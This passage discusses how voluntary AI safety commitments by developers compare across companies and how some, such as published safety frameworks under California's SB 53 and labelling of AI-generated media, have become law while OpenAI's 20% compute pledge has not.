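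This evidence comes from few companies, and some of it has other possible explanations. In the White House study, members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other companies averaged 41%. Membership may not have caused any of that difference, because the members are also the largest developers, with the most staff to write reports and the most journalists watching them.

Some voluntary promises have become law, which is how the companies said in 2023 that the promises would end. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish the kind of safety framework companies promised in Seoul. It also forbids them to make materially false statements about whether they follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Another California law requires large providers to mark AI-generated images and sound. These promises were easy for legislators to copy because companies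 were already keeping them, and the laws now stop a company from quietly giving them up. Nobody has written OpenAI's 20% compute pledge into law. Legislators would first have to settle what it left open, including which year's compute to count, which work qualifies and who can see the records.
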